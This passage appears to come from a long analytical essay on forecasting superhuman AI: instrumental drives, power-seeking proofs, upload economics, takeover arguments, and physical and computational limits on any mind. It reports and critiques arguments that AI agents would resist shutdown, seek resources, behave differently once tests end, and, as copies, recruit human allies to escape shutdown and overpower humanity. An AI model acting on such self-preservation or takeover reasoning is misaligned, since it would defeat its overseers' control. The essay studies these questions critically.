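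Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His opening example is a chess-playing robot. Without careful design, he thought, even this robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it win more games.

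Real chess programs do not behave this way. Stockfish searches through board positions, and nothing in the search represents the computer it runs on or the person who might unplug it. Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that understands itself as part of the world, considers plans that involve more than moving pieces, and has a goal that extends beyond the current game. An engine whose only goal was to win the current game within the next hour would have little reason to accumulate money.

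The same reasoning can work backwards, from an artefact to its maker. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine whose purpose they can't guess. If it had superconducting cables, they could infer that some part of it needed to move electrical energy efficiently and that its designers were very capable, even without learning what the energy was for. They would then know more about the method than the goal, whereas with a chess engine they know more about the goal.

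### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the phrase "useful for almost any purpose" exact in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents in a mathematical model where the world is always in one of finitely many states. Each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it collects as much reward over time as possible.

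A small example shows how the argument works. An agent can accept shutdown, which puts it permanently in state S, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. It cares only about which state it ends up in.

1. Choose any four different rewards for S, A, B and C that make S the best. An optimal agent accepts shutdown.
2. Swap the reward of S with that of A. Now A is the best, so the agent stays on. Swapping S with B, or S with C, has the same effect.
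3. So for each reward function that favours shutdown, there are three rearranged versions that favour staying on.
4. If every arrangement is equally likely, an optimal agent stays on with probability 3/4. With n states to choose from instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. They prove that when the environment has certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions lead towards states with more power. In many environments, including a version of Pac-Man, this means staying alive, because survival can lead to many outcomes and death to only one.

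The proof is correct, but it covers only agents that behave optimally in a world they know completely. A 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the optimality requirement and covered many other ways of making decisions, provided that someone could redirect them towards different goals in a suitably symmetrical way. The more serious difficulty is that "most" counts every arrangement of rewards equally, while the designers of real systems choose the rewards deliberately. If they choose a reward function that favours accepting shutdown and the agent maximises it, the three rearranged versions are irrelevant.

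Turner later cautioned against using results about optimal policies as evidence about the systems that training produces. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. For example, a dog that gets biscuits for sitting in the kitchen learns to sit, and may also come to like the kitchen. On this view, forecasters need to know how training shapes an agent, which they can't learn by counting reward functions.

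In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's basic desires are random, and asks which of Bostrom's predictions would follow. He finds that rationality would bias the agent towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards self-improvement or acquiring resources. An agent with random desires is as likely to dislike owning a mine as to like it. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

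A real bias can also be of little help in predicting what an agent will choose. If one option is ten times as likely as each of 990 others, the agent will choose it only 10 times in 1,000.

Gallow and Turner agree on more than the title *Instrumental Divergence* suggests, including that staying on and having money usually give an agent more choices later. A defender of Bostrom could add that the lottery is a poor model of the goals people worry about. A company might build an agent to increase its profits or cure as many diseases as possible, and more resources nearly always help with such projects. That seems right to me as a matter of ordinary planning, but it makes the prediction conditional on the agent's goal. I would expect an agent with a large, open-ended goal in the outside world to value survival and resources, but the mathematics doesn't show whether an agent will have such a goal.

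### Competition and tracks

Robin Hanson's forecasts depend less on what any one agent wants. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he supposed that engineers had learned to scan human brains and run them as software, and that these "uploads" could copy themselves cheaply. As long as a copy could earn more than it cost to run, someone would gain by making another. The number of copies would therefore grow until wages fell to roughly the cost of running one, even if most uploads didn't want copies of themselves.

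Suppose that one upload in a million is willing to copy itself, its copies are also willing, and their number doubles every month. After twenty months they number 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, and outnumber everyone else. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular upload's motives could still predict that most uploads would be willing to copy themselves.

Predicting from selection works only if agents differ in how much they copy themselves, the copies inherit the difference, and nobody stops the copying. A government that controlled the computers could limit copying, and so could a single mind that had already outcompeted its rivals. Selection is therefore a better guide to a world of many competitors than to a world with one ruler, and the forecaster has to decide which to expect.

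Bostrom's "track hypothesis" covers both cases. Bostrom proposed it in his 1997 essay, which he revised in September 1998. It holds that civilisations roughly like ours have only one or a few long-term courses open to them, and that a civilisation which starts along one of these is unlikely to leave it. His argument has three main steps:

1. Better technology and better understanding make agents more able to shape the world to their desires.
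2. The same progress lets them reshape their desires to fit their higher-order desires, meaning their desires about what to want.
3. So if influential agents hold only a few highest-level desires, the world has only a few states towards which it could settle.

He illustrated this with a deliberately silly story. In it, every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, and either one wins and keeps converts so well that it takes over its planet. The religion then turns as much of the cosmos as it can into giant centrifuges spinning trillions of copies of a prayer. A forecaster who knew this could predict the far future of any such civilisation, except for the name on the prayers, while knowing almost nothing about its next century.

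Bostrom also listed candidates for the real tracks, including maximum pleasure, maximum reproduction (for which he cited Hanson), the average of what present humans want to want, and annihilation. He said he had chosen them arbitrarily and endorsed none of them. The weakest assumption is that there are few highest-level desires. Powerful agents with different desires might compromise, and there are far more possible compromises than pure goals. People might also value variety for its own sake, or never settle what they want. The hypothesis does support the more modest conclusion that as agents become more powerful, their goals explain more of what happens, and accidents and shortages explain less.

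The same essay also gives a reason for caution in predicting conduct from intelligence. Bostrom argued that nearly every advanced civilisation would have reason to colonise space, since it could get more of whatever it valued by expanding. He thought it would be extraordinary if none of billions of civilisations did so. But he also considered that there might be a sound reason against expanding that people haven't thought of and every superintelligence would discover, in which case all of them might stay at home. A mind's better reasoning therefore supports the prediction that it will expand only if people have already found the considerations that matter most.

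### Easy and hard calls

The best-known recent use of Vingean uncertainty is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube dropped into hot water will end up, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. They regard the date of superintelligence and the details of what it would do as hard calls, but consider it an easy call that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

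An ice cube melts because nearly every arrangement of its molecules leads to melting, with no search for that outcome. A chess engine wins because it searches for the tiny fraction of possible move sequences that lead to a win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives a system strange preferences that nobody intended, that hardly any such preferences would be best satisfied by a world with living people in it, and that a superintelligence would get its way. Their argument relies on both kinds of reasoning. The claim about preferences resembles the ice cube example, and the claim about getting its way resembles the chess example. If a forecaster gives each of the three steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 51% chance, which is alarming but too uncertain to make this an easy prediction.

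Some critics doubt that the system would have a fixed goal. Stockfish has the same goal in every game, but a current language model may behave like a different character when a user gives it different instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks must keep steering around obstacles towards some result, however it works internally. That is plausible within a single task, but it is less clear that the system would pursue the same result in every task, or that its many copies would all pursue the same one.

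The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review of the book, criticised its comparison between training and evolution. Evolution "trained" people to have children, but they invented contraception. Evolution couldn't look ahead, whereas AI developers can test a system in many artificial situations and retrain it when they dislike what they see. His objection weakens the argument that the preferences must turn out badly, but they still could, since a capable system might behave differently once it could tell that a test was over.

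Other critics think the comparison with chess makes the world look too much like a contest. In chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, the rules never change, and nobody can offer a trade. Governments, companies and people often do better by cooperating, even when they want different things. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that agents trade when each has something the other can't simply take, and that a superintelligence might soon need nothing from people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limits are so severe that a machine can leave people far behind.

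The odds games suggest that the two sides would have to settle how much people's head start is worth. People would begin any conflict with the factories, the armies and the power to switch machines off, which is like starting several pieces ahead. In chess, such a lead can be enough to beat a much better player, but the same lead may fail against the next version. Players could estimate the value of a knight because Smerdon and Komodo played six games, resetting the pieces each time, and people might not get repeated trials in a real conflict.

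## What is the least that machine minds could do beyond us?

Forecasters can work out some of what a superhuman mind could do without knowing what it would want. One way is to assume that a machine thinks no better than a capable person, then add only the advantages that computers already have. This gives a lower bound, because a mind that also thought better than people would have the same advantages and could do at least as much.

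### Six advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The first is the speed of input and output. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a book of 100,000 words. The second is faster processing, because more computing power lets a program take each step sooner or take many steps in parallel. The third is memory. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, whereas a program can work with a whole document in view, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet.

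The other three exist because a program is separate from the machine it runs on. It can move to a better computer ("substrate independence"), whereas nobody can move into a faster brain. It can also be copied without loss, including everything it has learned. Every new surgeon has to train for more than ten years, but a trained program can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file. Finally, copies can share experience. If they are nearly identical, engineers can average the changes that learning makes in each one and apply the result to all of them. However, a recording of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to teach a copy how to decide well.

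Genewein and colleagues also mention drawbacks of digital minds. Brains may use less energy than digital computers for the same work. Neil Lawrence, a researcher they cite, argues that people form deep concepts partly because they communicate so slowly. People can pass on only a few words a second, so they have to find the idea that sums up the rest, which a machine that can transmit everything may never need to do.

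### How fast computing power grows

The value of these advantages depends on how much computing power is available. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. This measure treats better programs as extra hardware, so if a new method reaches the same result with a third of the calculations, the existing computers count as three times as many. In their estimate, each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and programs become three times as efficient. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to 10.

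The first two rates multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation used in the largest training runs. The third is less certain. Some estimates put it at six, which would raise the total to 22.5. Researchers also measure it on tasks machines can already do, such as matching a 2012 program at recognising images, and the rate could be different for harder tasks.

This growth may not last. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute, and so the number of copies that could run, by ten billion. But spending would have to rise about 9,500-fold. If it began at $100 billion a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy within eight years. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a figure that leaves out spending growth, in which the computing cost of a fixed job falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs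 $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. More advanced systems may need more computation for each task, which would cancel some of the saving. The fourfold figure is better for a lower bound, though the best-known argument of this kind doesn't depend on growth.

### A population of ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that machines with only human-level abilities could overpower humanity if they all tried to. They could be very numerous because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used in training would then be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million copies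 running for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

The computation needed to run each mind is the easiest number to challenge. Karnofsky's figure is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and Hutter cites estimates of the brain's capacity between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At 10¹⁶, the population shrinks to three million, which is still more people than any company employs. They would do three million years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at 200,000 person-years of expert labour in about the same time. Three million workers would have enough hours to meet it, though they might still fall short if they organised themselves badly.

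The argument is weaker on whether the copies would win than on how many there could be. Karnofsky sets aside why the copies would attack and assumes that they do, so his conclusion is only about what they could do. People could respond by switching off the servers. He answers that the copies could recruit human allies, rent computers through them and build up a base that is safe from shutdown. That might work, but nobody has tested it, and the copies' opponents would start out in control of the power stations. The workforce estimate only requires dividing one uncertain number by another, and someone can accept it while doubting that the workforce would win a war.

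### What practice would add

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses research on human experts to ask how skilled machines could become. Experts usually recognise a familiar kind of situation instead of working through a long list of options. A fire officer who sees a burning garage recognises the kind of fire, and knows what to watch for and what usually works. People build the mental models that make this possible through practice, but only if they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good, while parole officers and stockbrokers do not, however long they have been in the job. Sotala argues that a machine could surpass people with models roughly like those of human experts.

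Sotala uses Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events, as an example of what better use of ordinary abilities can achieve. Scores ran from 0 for perfect foresight to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. By the end of the first year the best forecasters had 0.25 and the others 0.37, and a year later the best had reached 0.07. One of their main techniques was to split a question into smaller ones and research each, which is slow and makes it easy to lose track of the whole. Sotala suggests that a machine could give each smaller question to a separate process while another process combined the answers.

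Faster thinking doesn't by itself give a machine more practice. A weather forecaster has to wait until the next day to find out whether she was right, and so would a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. Copies that share their experience would help much more. A thousand of them, each forecasting for a different town, would collect 10,000 results in ten days, about as many as one person collects in a forty-year career. But ten days in July would teach them nothing about blizzards. And if it takes three years to find out whether a parole decision was right, a million copies would have to wait three years too. In chess, by contrast, a program can practice as fast as its hardware allows, because it can play against itself.

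In a 2016 draft, Sotala considered it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. He dropped that claim from the revised abstract and kept a weaker one, that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world abilities in a relatively short time.

### Waiting for experiments

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose that a project spends a share w of its time waiting, and that thinking becomes s times faster. The whole project then becomes

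1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. Take a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the nine years shrink to 33 days, but the year of experiments remains. The project takes about thirteen months, so it is only about 9 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it 10 times faster.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is a million times faster |
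|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 999 |
| None | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Amdahl's law also changes the conclusion of a famous argument for a literal singularity, which Hutter traces to Ray Solomonoff and gives in Yudkowsky's words. In this argument, computer speeds double every two years of work. Once the computers do the work themselves, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. But if a tenth of the original two years, or about ten weeks, is spent waiting for factories and test results, no doubling can take less than ten weeks and speed always stays finite. It would still double about five times a year, far faster than anything in the history of computing.

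Max More made a similar objection, without the formula, in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea. He argued that human-level but very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and would need the cooperation of slower people. He thought a few of them would change little, and that millions working together would bring impressively quick progress but no sudden break with the past.

More is right about some experiments, since nobody can learn in less than five years whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years. But the total waiting time isn't fixed, because fast thinkers would plan their work differently. If the year of experiments in the ten-year project consisted of three four-month experiments that could run side by side, the waiting would fall to four months and the speed-up would rise from 9 to about 24. Fast thinkers could also spend years of their own time choosing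 experiments that settled several questions at once, or looking for answers in existing data.

A fast mind's colleagues could be copies of itself, which weakens his point about slower people. But it would still need whoever owns the laboratory, approves the drug or buys the product. Where it needs none of these people, work can quickly become much faster. Claude's eleven-day translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem involved almost no waiting. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar case in which AI rewrote Bun, a 500,000-line program, in another programming language in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 200 lines a day would need about ten years. The lower bound is therefore high in mathematics and programming and much lower in medicine. AI research is in between, because even digital researchers have to wait for large experiments to run.

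### What more copies would add

Amdahl's law limits the gain from running more copies of a mind as well as the gain from speeding it up. If 5% of a job has to be done one step after another, a million workers can finish it at most 20 times faster than one.

Copies can also attempt the whole job separately and keep the best result, but the gains from this shrink fast. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. Doing a thousand times as much work therefore adds only about half as much improvement as the first thousand attempts did. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. Identical copies may all overlook the same thing, and then more attempts would not help.

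Hutter doubts that groups become reliably smarter as they grow. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and its quality. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups gain mainly from dividing up work and from having members with different skills. They don't know whether a group of near-identical models would get the benefit of different skills. Training the copies differently might help, but it would make them less able to share what they learn.

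Even small gains per copy can add up if many copies can be run. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people took decades. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with artificial researchers could run twenty times as many within hours by moving computers from other jobs. Even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as they might, the number of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty for a while.

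### Inside and outside a faster society

In Hutter's accelerating simulated world, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, so the only change the minds notice is that the physical world seems to slow down. At a thousand times normal speed, a mind that wrote to a person outside would wait almost three years for a reply that took that person one day. Hutter adds that people outside would seem slow to these minds, but not stupid.

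If only the minds sped up, and not their surroundings, each mind would have more time to think about every observation but would get fewer observations per hour of thought. Hutter expects this to improve decisions up to a point, since there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with little information. The wait for new observations is how the fast thinker would experience the delay in Amdahl's formula.

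People outside the society would have a harder time following it. At first they could record what happened and play it back slowly. But if the society ran at a thousand times normal speed, someone who watched for a year without sleep would get through less than nine hours of recordings. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only rough quantities such as the computers' heat output. The data passing between the minds might look like random noise, as well-compressed data does. Hutter concludes that outsiders might no longer connect what they saw with intelligence.

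None of this requires the minds inside to think better than people do. People lose track of these minds because there is too much to follow, whereas Vinge's goldfish failed to understand people because of a difference in kind. The minds could send out summaries at a rate people can absorb, but readers would then depend on the minds' choice of what to include, much as citizens depend on a government's account of its own work. Hutter also thinks a slow replay might let outsiders understand the society if human intelligence is already close to the highest possible, though he considers it unlikely that human intelligence is near that limit.

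If the minds expanded their computers instead of improving a fixed amount of hardware, they would compete with people outside for land, energy and materials, and Hutter expects the slower side to lose.

### The abstraction barrier

This lower bound depends on the assumption that the machine thinks as well as a person. Genewein and colleagues discuss a reason why it might not, even if it did as well as people on most tests. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed that systems that learn mainly from human writing face an "abstraction barrier". They may recombine human concepts brilliantly but be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The group imagines training a modern model on as much text as today, but with its scientific content limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus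 and the idea of universal gravitation.

A machine trained only on books from before 1650 probably wouldn't discover relativity, but no person in 1650 would have either. Humanity needed more than two hundred years to get from Newton to Einstein, with better telescopes and many experiments. A fair comparison would give the machine instruments as well as books, and a few centuries of its own time. There is some evidence that machines can go beyond what people have taught them. AlphaZero developed chess concepts without seeing human games, and a small network found its own way of doing clock arithmetic. But both learned by practising a task with clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about a system that learns mostly by reading.

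If machines really can't form new concepts, making a million copies of one wouldn't remove that barrier. Genewein and colleagues think such a group could still go far beyond human level because of its size and speed. That is plausible for work that combines known ideas, which is most work and may include proving the Riemann hypothesis. It is much less plausible for founding a new science. To get past the barrier, machines might have to learn directly from the physical world and test their new concepts there. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck" because the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes would limit progress.

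The lower bound gives no estimate of the quality of thought, even for a machine with every human ability. Speed and numbers are two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, and a forecaster can estimate both by multiplying quantities that people already understand, but there is no such calculation for a mind that thinks better. A fast society of human-level minds might try to design one. The forecaster could estimate how many thousands of years of work they would put into it, but not whether they would succeed. Someone who had applied the same method to chimpanzees a few million years ago might have predicted a large population of very quick apes that remembered every fruit tree and learned one another's tricks at once, but would not have predicted algebra.

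## What limits bind every mind?

While a lower bound on superhuman ability adds up advantages that people already understand, an upper bound identifies what no mind could do, however clever. Forecasters can set an upper bound without knowing anything about a superhuman mind's design or goals. Heninger and Johnson (2023) take this approach in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They imagine a mind with unlimited memory, speed and cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on this mind also applies to lesser minds.

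A correct upper bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, no one will ever run faster than light, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict the next Olympic 100 metres. So for each limit, the forecaster also has to ask how far it lies above anything a mind would need to do.

### Energy, speed and storage

Physics limits how fast a computer can send signals, how little energy it can use, how fast it can calculate and how much it can store.

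| Limit | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | c | 300,000 km a second |
| Landauer: least energy to erase one bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann: fastest processing by a mass m | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein: most information in a sphere of radius R with energy E | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg in a one-litre sphere |

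Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins, h is Planck's constant, and ħ is h divided by 2π.

The speed of light matters most for very fast minds. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a question and its answer take at least 133 milliseconds. People barely notice this delay, but a mind that thought a million times faster would experience it as 37 hours. To keep the delay to a fifth of a second of its own time, the mind would have to fit in a space about 30 metres across. A fast mind must therefore be small, or its parts must work for long periods without exchanging signals. This is one of the few things physics implies about how a mind would think, and it gives some support to Vinge's guess that a superhuman mind would be a society.

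Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release some heat. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. One operation erases many bits, but even if it erases a thousand, the chip uses 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient but still very far from the limit.

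A computer that reached Landauer's limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. At a thousand bits per calculation, it would perform 7 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, 700 times the higher of the two estimates of the brain's capacity that Hutter cites. The limit therefore leaves room for minds that do far more than ours with the same energy. It is also lower at colder temperatures, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid it by using only reversible steps, which erase nothing.

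Hans Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics, which sets a maximum speed at which a system with a given energy can change. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin to calculate a similar limit for a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" of 4mc²/h, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to turn all its mass into energy, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Engineers who started from 10¹⁵ operations a second and doubled the speed every two years would need more than 230 years to reach the limit.

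Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same kind of calculation to all the matter there is, and gives an upper bound of about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began. By coincidence, Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games is also about 10¹²⁰, so no mind will ever play chess by going through all of them. But many games pass through the same positions, and only about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions are legal. At one position per operation, the ultimate laptop could run through these in about a microsecond. It couldn't store a list of them, though, because the list would exceed Bekenstein's limit on how much information a computer of its size can hold.

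Physical limits rule out some methods, such as exhaustive search, but a mind may reach the same result by a better method. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every human after examining a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until a forecast is worthless. If errors grow at a rate L, a forecaster who starts with an error δ and can tolerate an error Δ can see ahead for a time

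T = (1/L) ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, the forecaster must multiply the precision of the measurement to predict each additional step. Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the discs on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²), to the size of a disc. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics forbids perfect measurement. For an ideal 80-gram ball, it would allow a position error of perhaps 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, but even this precision would extend the forecast to only a little over twenty bounces.

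Weather is the best-known example. If forecast errors double every two days, their growth rate L is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by (ln 1000)/L, or about 20 days.

The practical gain is probably smaller, because L isn't the same at every scale. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Suppose an error in a storm-sized feature takes a week to ruin the forecast, an error in a feature half that size takes half a week to grow to storm size, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. Even the finest measurements would then never extend the forecast past two weeks. Two weeks is also the limit usually given for forecasts of day-to-day weather, for instance in the forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*.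 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days.

This limit is less firmly established than the speed of light. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, and got forecasts that kept some skill for more than 30 days. But they found those adjustments by using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do, and some of the adjustments compensated for the model's faults. Their result suggests that meteorologists may have placed the limit too early, but doesn't show that no limit exists.

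A mind may also succeed at a task without being able to predict far ahead. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that Heninger's calculation leaves out the player. A real player watches the ball and uses the flippers when it comes back, without planning twenty bounces ahead. Heninger thought that chaos still limits a player's skill. It probably does, but his calculation doesn't show where that limit is or whether human players are near it.

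Chaos can even help an agent that can intervene, because a small push has large effects later. In the 1980s, NASA used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel, by timing small course changes around the Moon. A capable mind can also often do without the unpredictable information. For example, a farmer who can't know next month's rainfall can dig a reservoir. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that people with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that work however the unpredictable things turn out. It is harder to say how much chaos limits forecasts of human affairs, since AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour in people at every scale.

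### Questions no program can answer

Some limits would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. His argument, in modern form, has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program H always answers this question correctly.
2. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
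3. Now give D its own code. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

A superhuman mind running on a computer is a program, so it can't determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually halt. Like Rice's theorem, this limit still allows people to prove things about particular programs, and a better mind could do this for many more of them.

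It can be hard to determine whether even a small Turing machine will ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that any five-state, two-symbol machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. Researchers have also constructed a two-symbol machine with fewer than 750 states that, when started on a blank tape, stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. A superhuman mind could adopt stronger axioms, but it would need a reason to trust them.

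### Questions that take too long

Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time. The class P contains the problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

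A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how researchers solved it for 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has almost 99,000 digits, so even Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations could list only a tiny fraction of them. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01% of the best. In May 2004 they proved that no route was shorter than his. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

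The Swedish case is consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every method for this problem is slow on some maps, but the maps people care about may not be among them. People also rarely need the perfect answer. Helsgaun's route would have been just as useful to a delivery company in June 2003, when a route 69 units shorter was still conceivable. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equaled NP, while codes remain unbroken.

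Codes are different because their designers choose problems that are hard in almost every case. One common type of code has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. If trying a key erases at least one bit, Landauer's limit implies that trying them all at room temperature would take over 10⁵⁶ joules, or more than 10²² years of the Sun's output. A forecaster can therefore be confident that no mind will break such a code by trying every key on an ordinary computer. But nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break the code, and a superhuman mind might find one or trick someone into revealing the key.

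Many limits in computer science rest on unproved assumptions of this kind, and one of them failed in October 2026. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any set of answers to n yes-or-no questions satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three particular answers. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. Hundreds of papers derived limits on other problems from it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had found methods faster than the hypothesis allows. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Paturi was surprised, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

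In the new methods, the exponent is about n log log n/√(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. The methods therefore don't violate an assumption from 1990 that no method can reduce the exponent to a fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the old results survive with slightly weaker numbers if researchers go back to that assumption.

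The methods are also useless in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that no method in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could beat existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down. OpenAI's method falls outside this class, but he estimates that it needs even larger problems to beat existing ones. The paper is a single-author preprint written with Claude, and its figures rest on a simplified cost model, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the methods to be usable.

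A month later the two companies announced a proof of a limit on computation. The determinant of an n × n grid of numbers adds up products of entries, giving half of them a minus sign, and computers can calculate it quickly. The permanent adds up the same products without the minus signs, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can produce it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that under Anthropic's proof of this conjecture, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independent checkers had accepted the Lean version of the proof, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result does not settle whether P equals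 NP.

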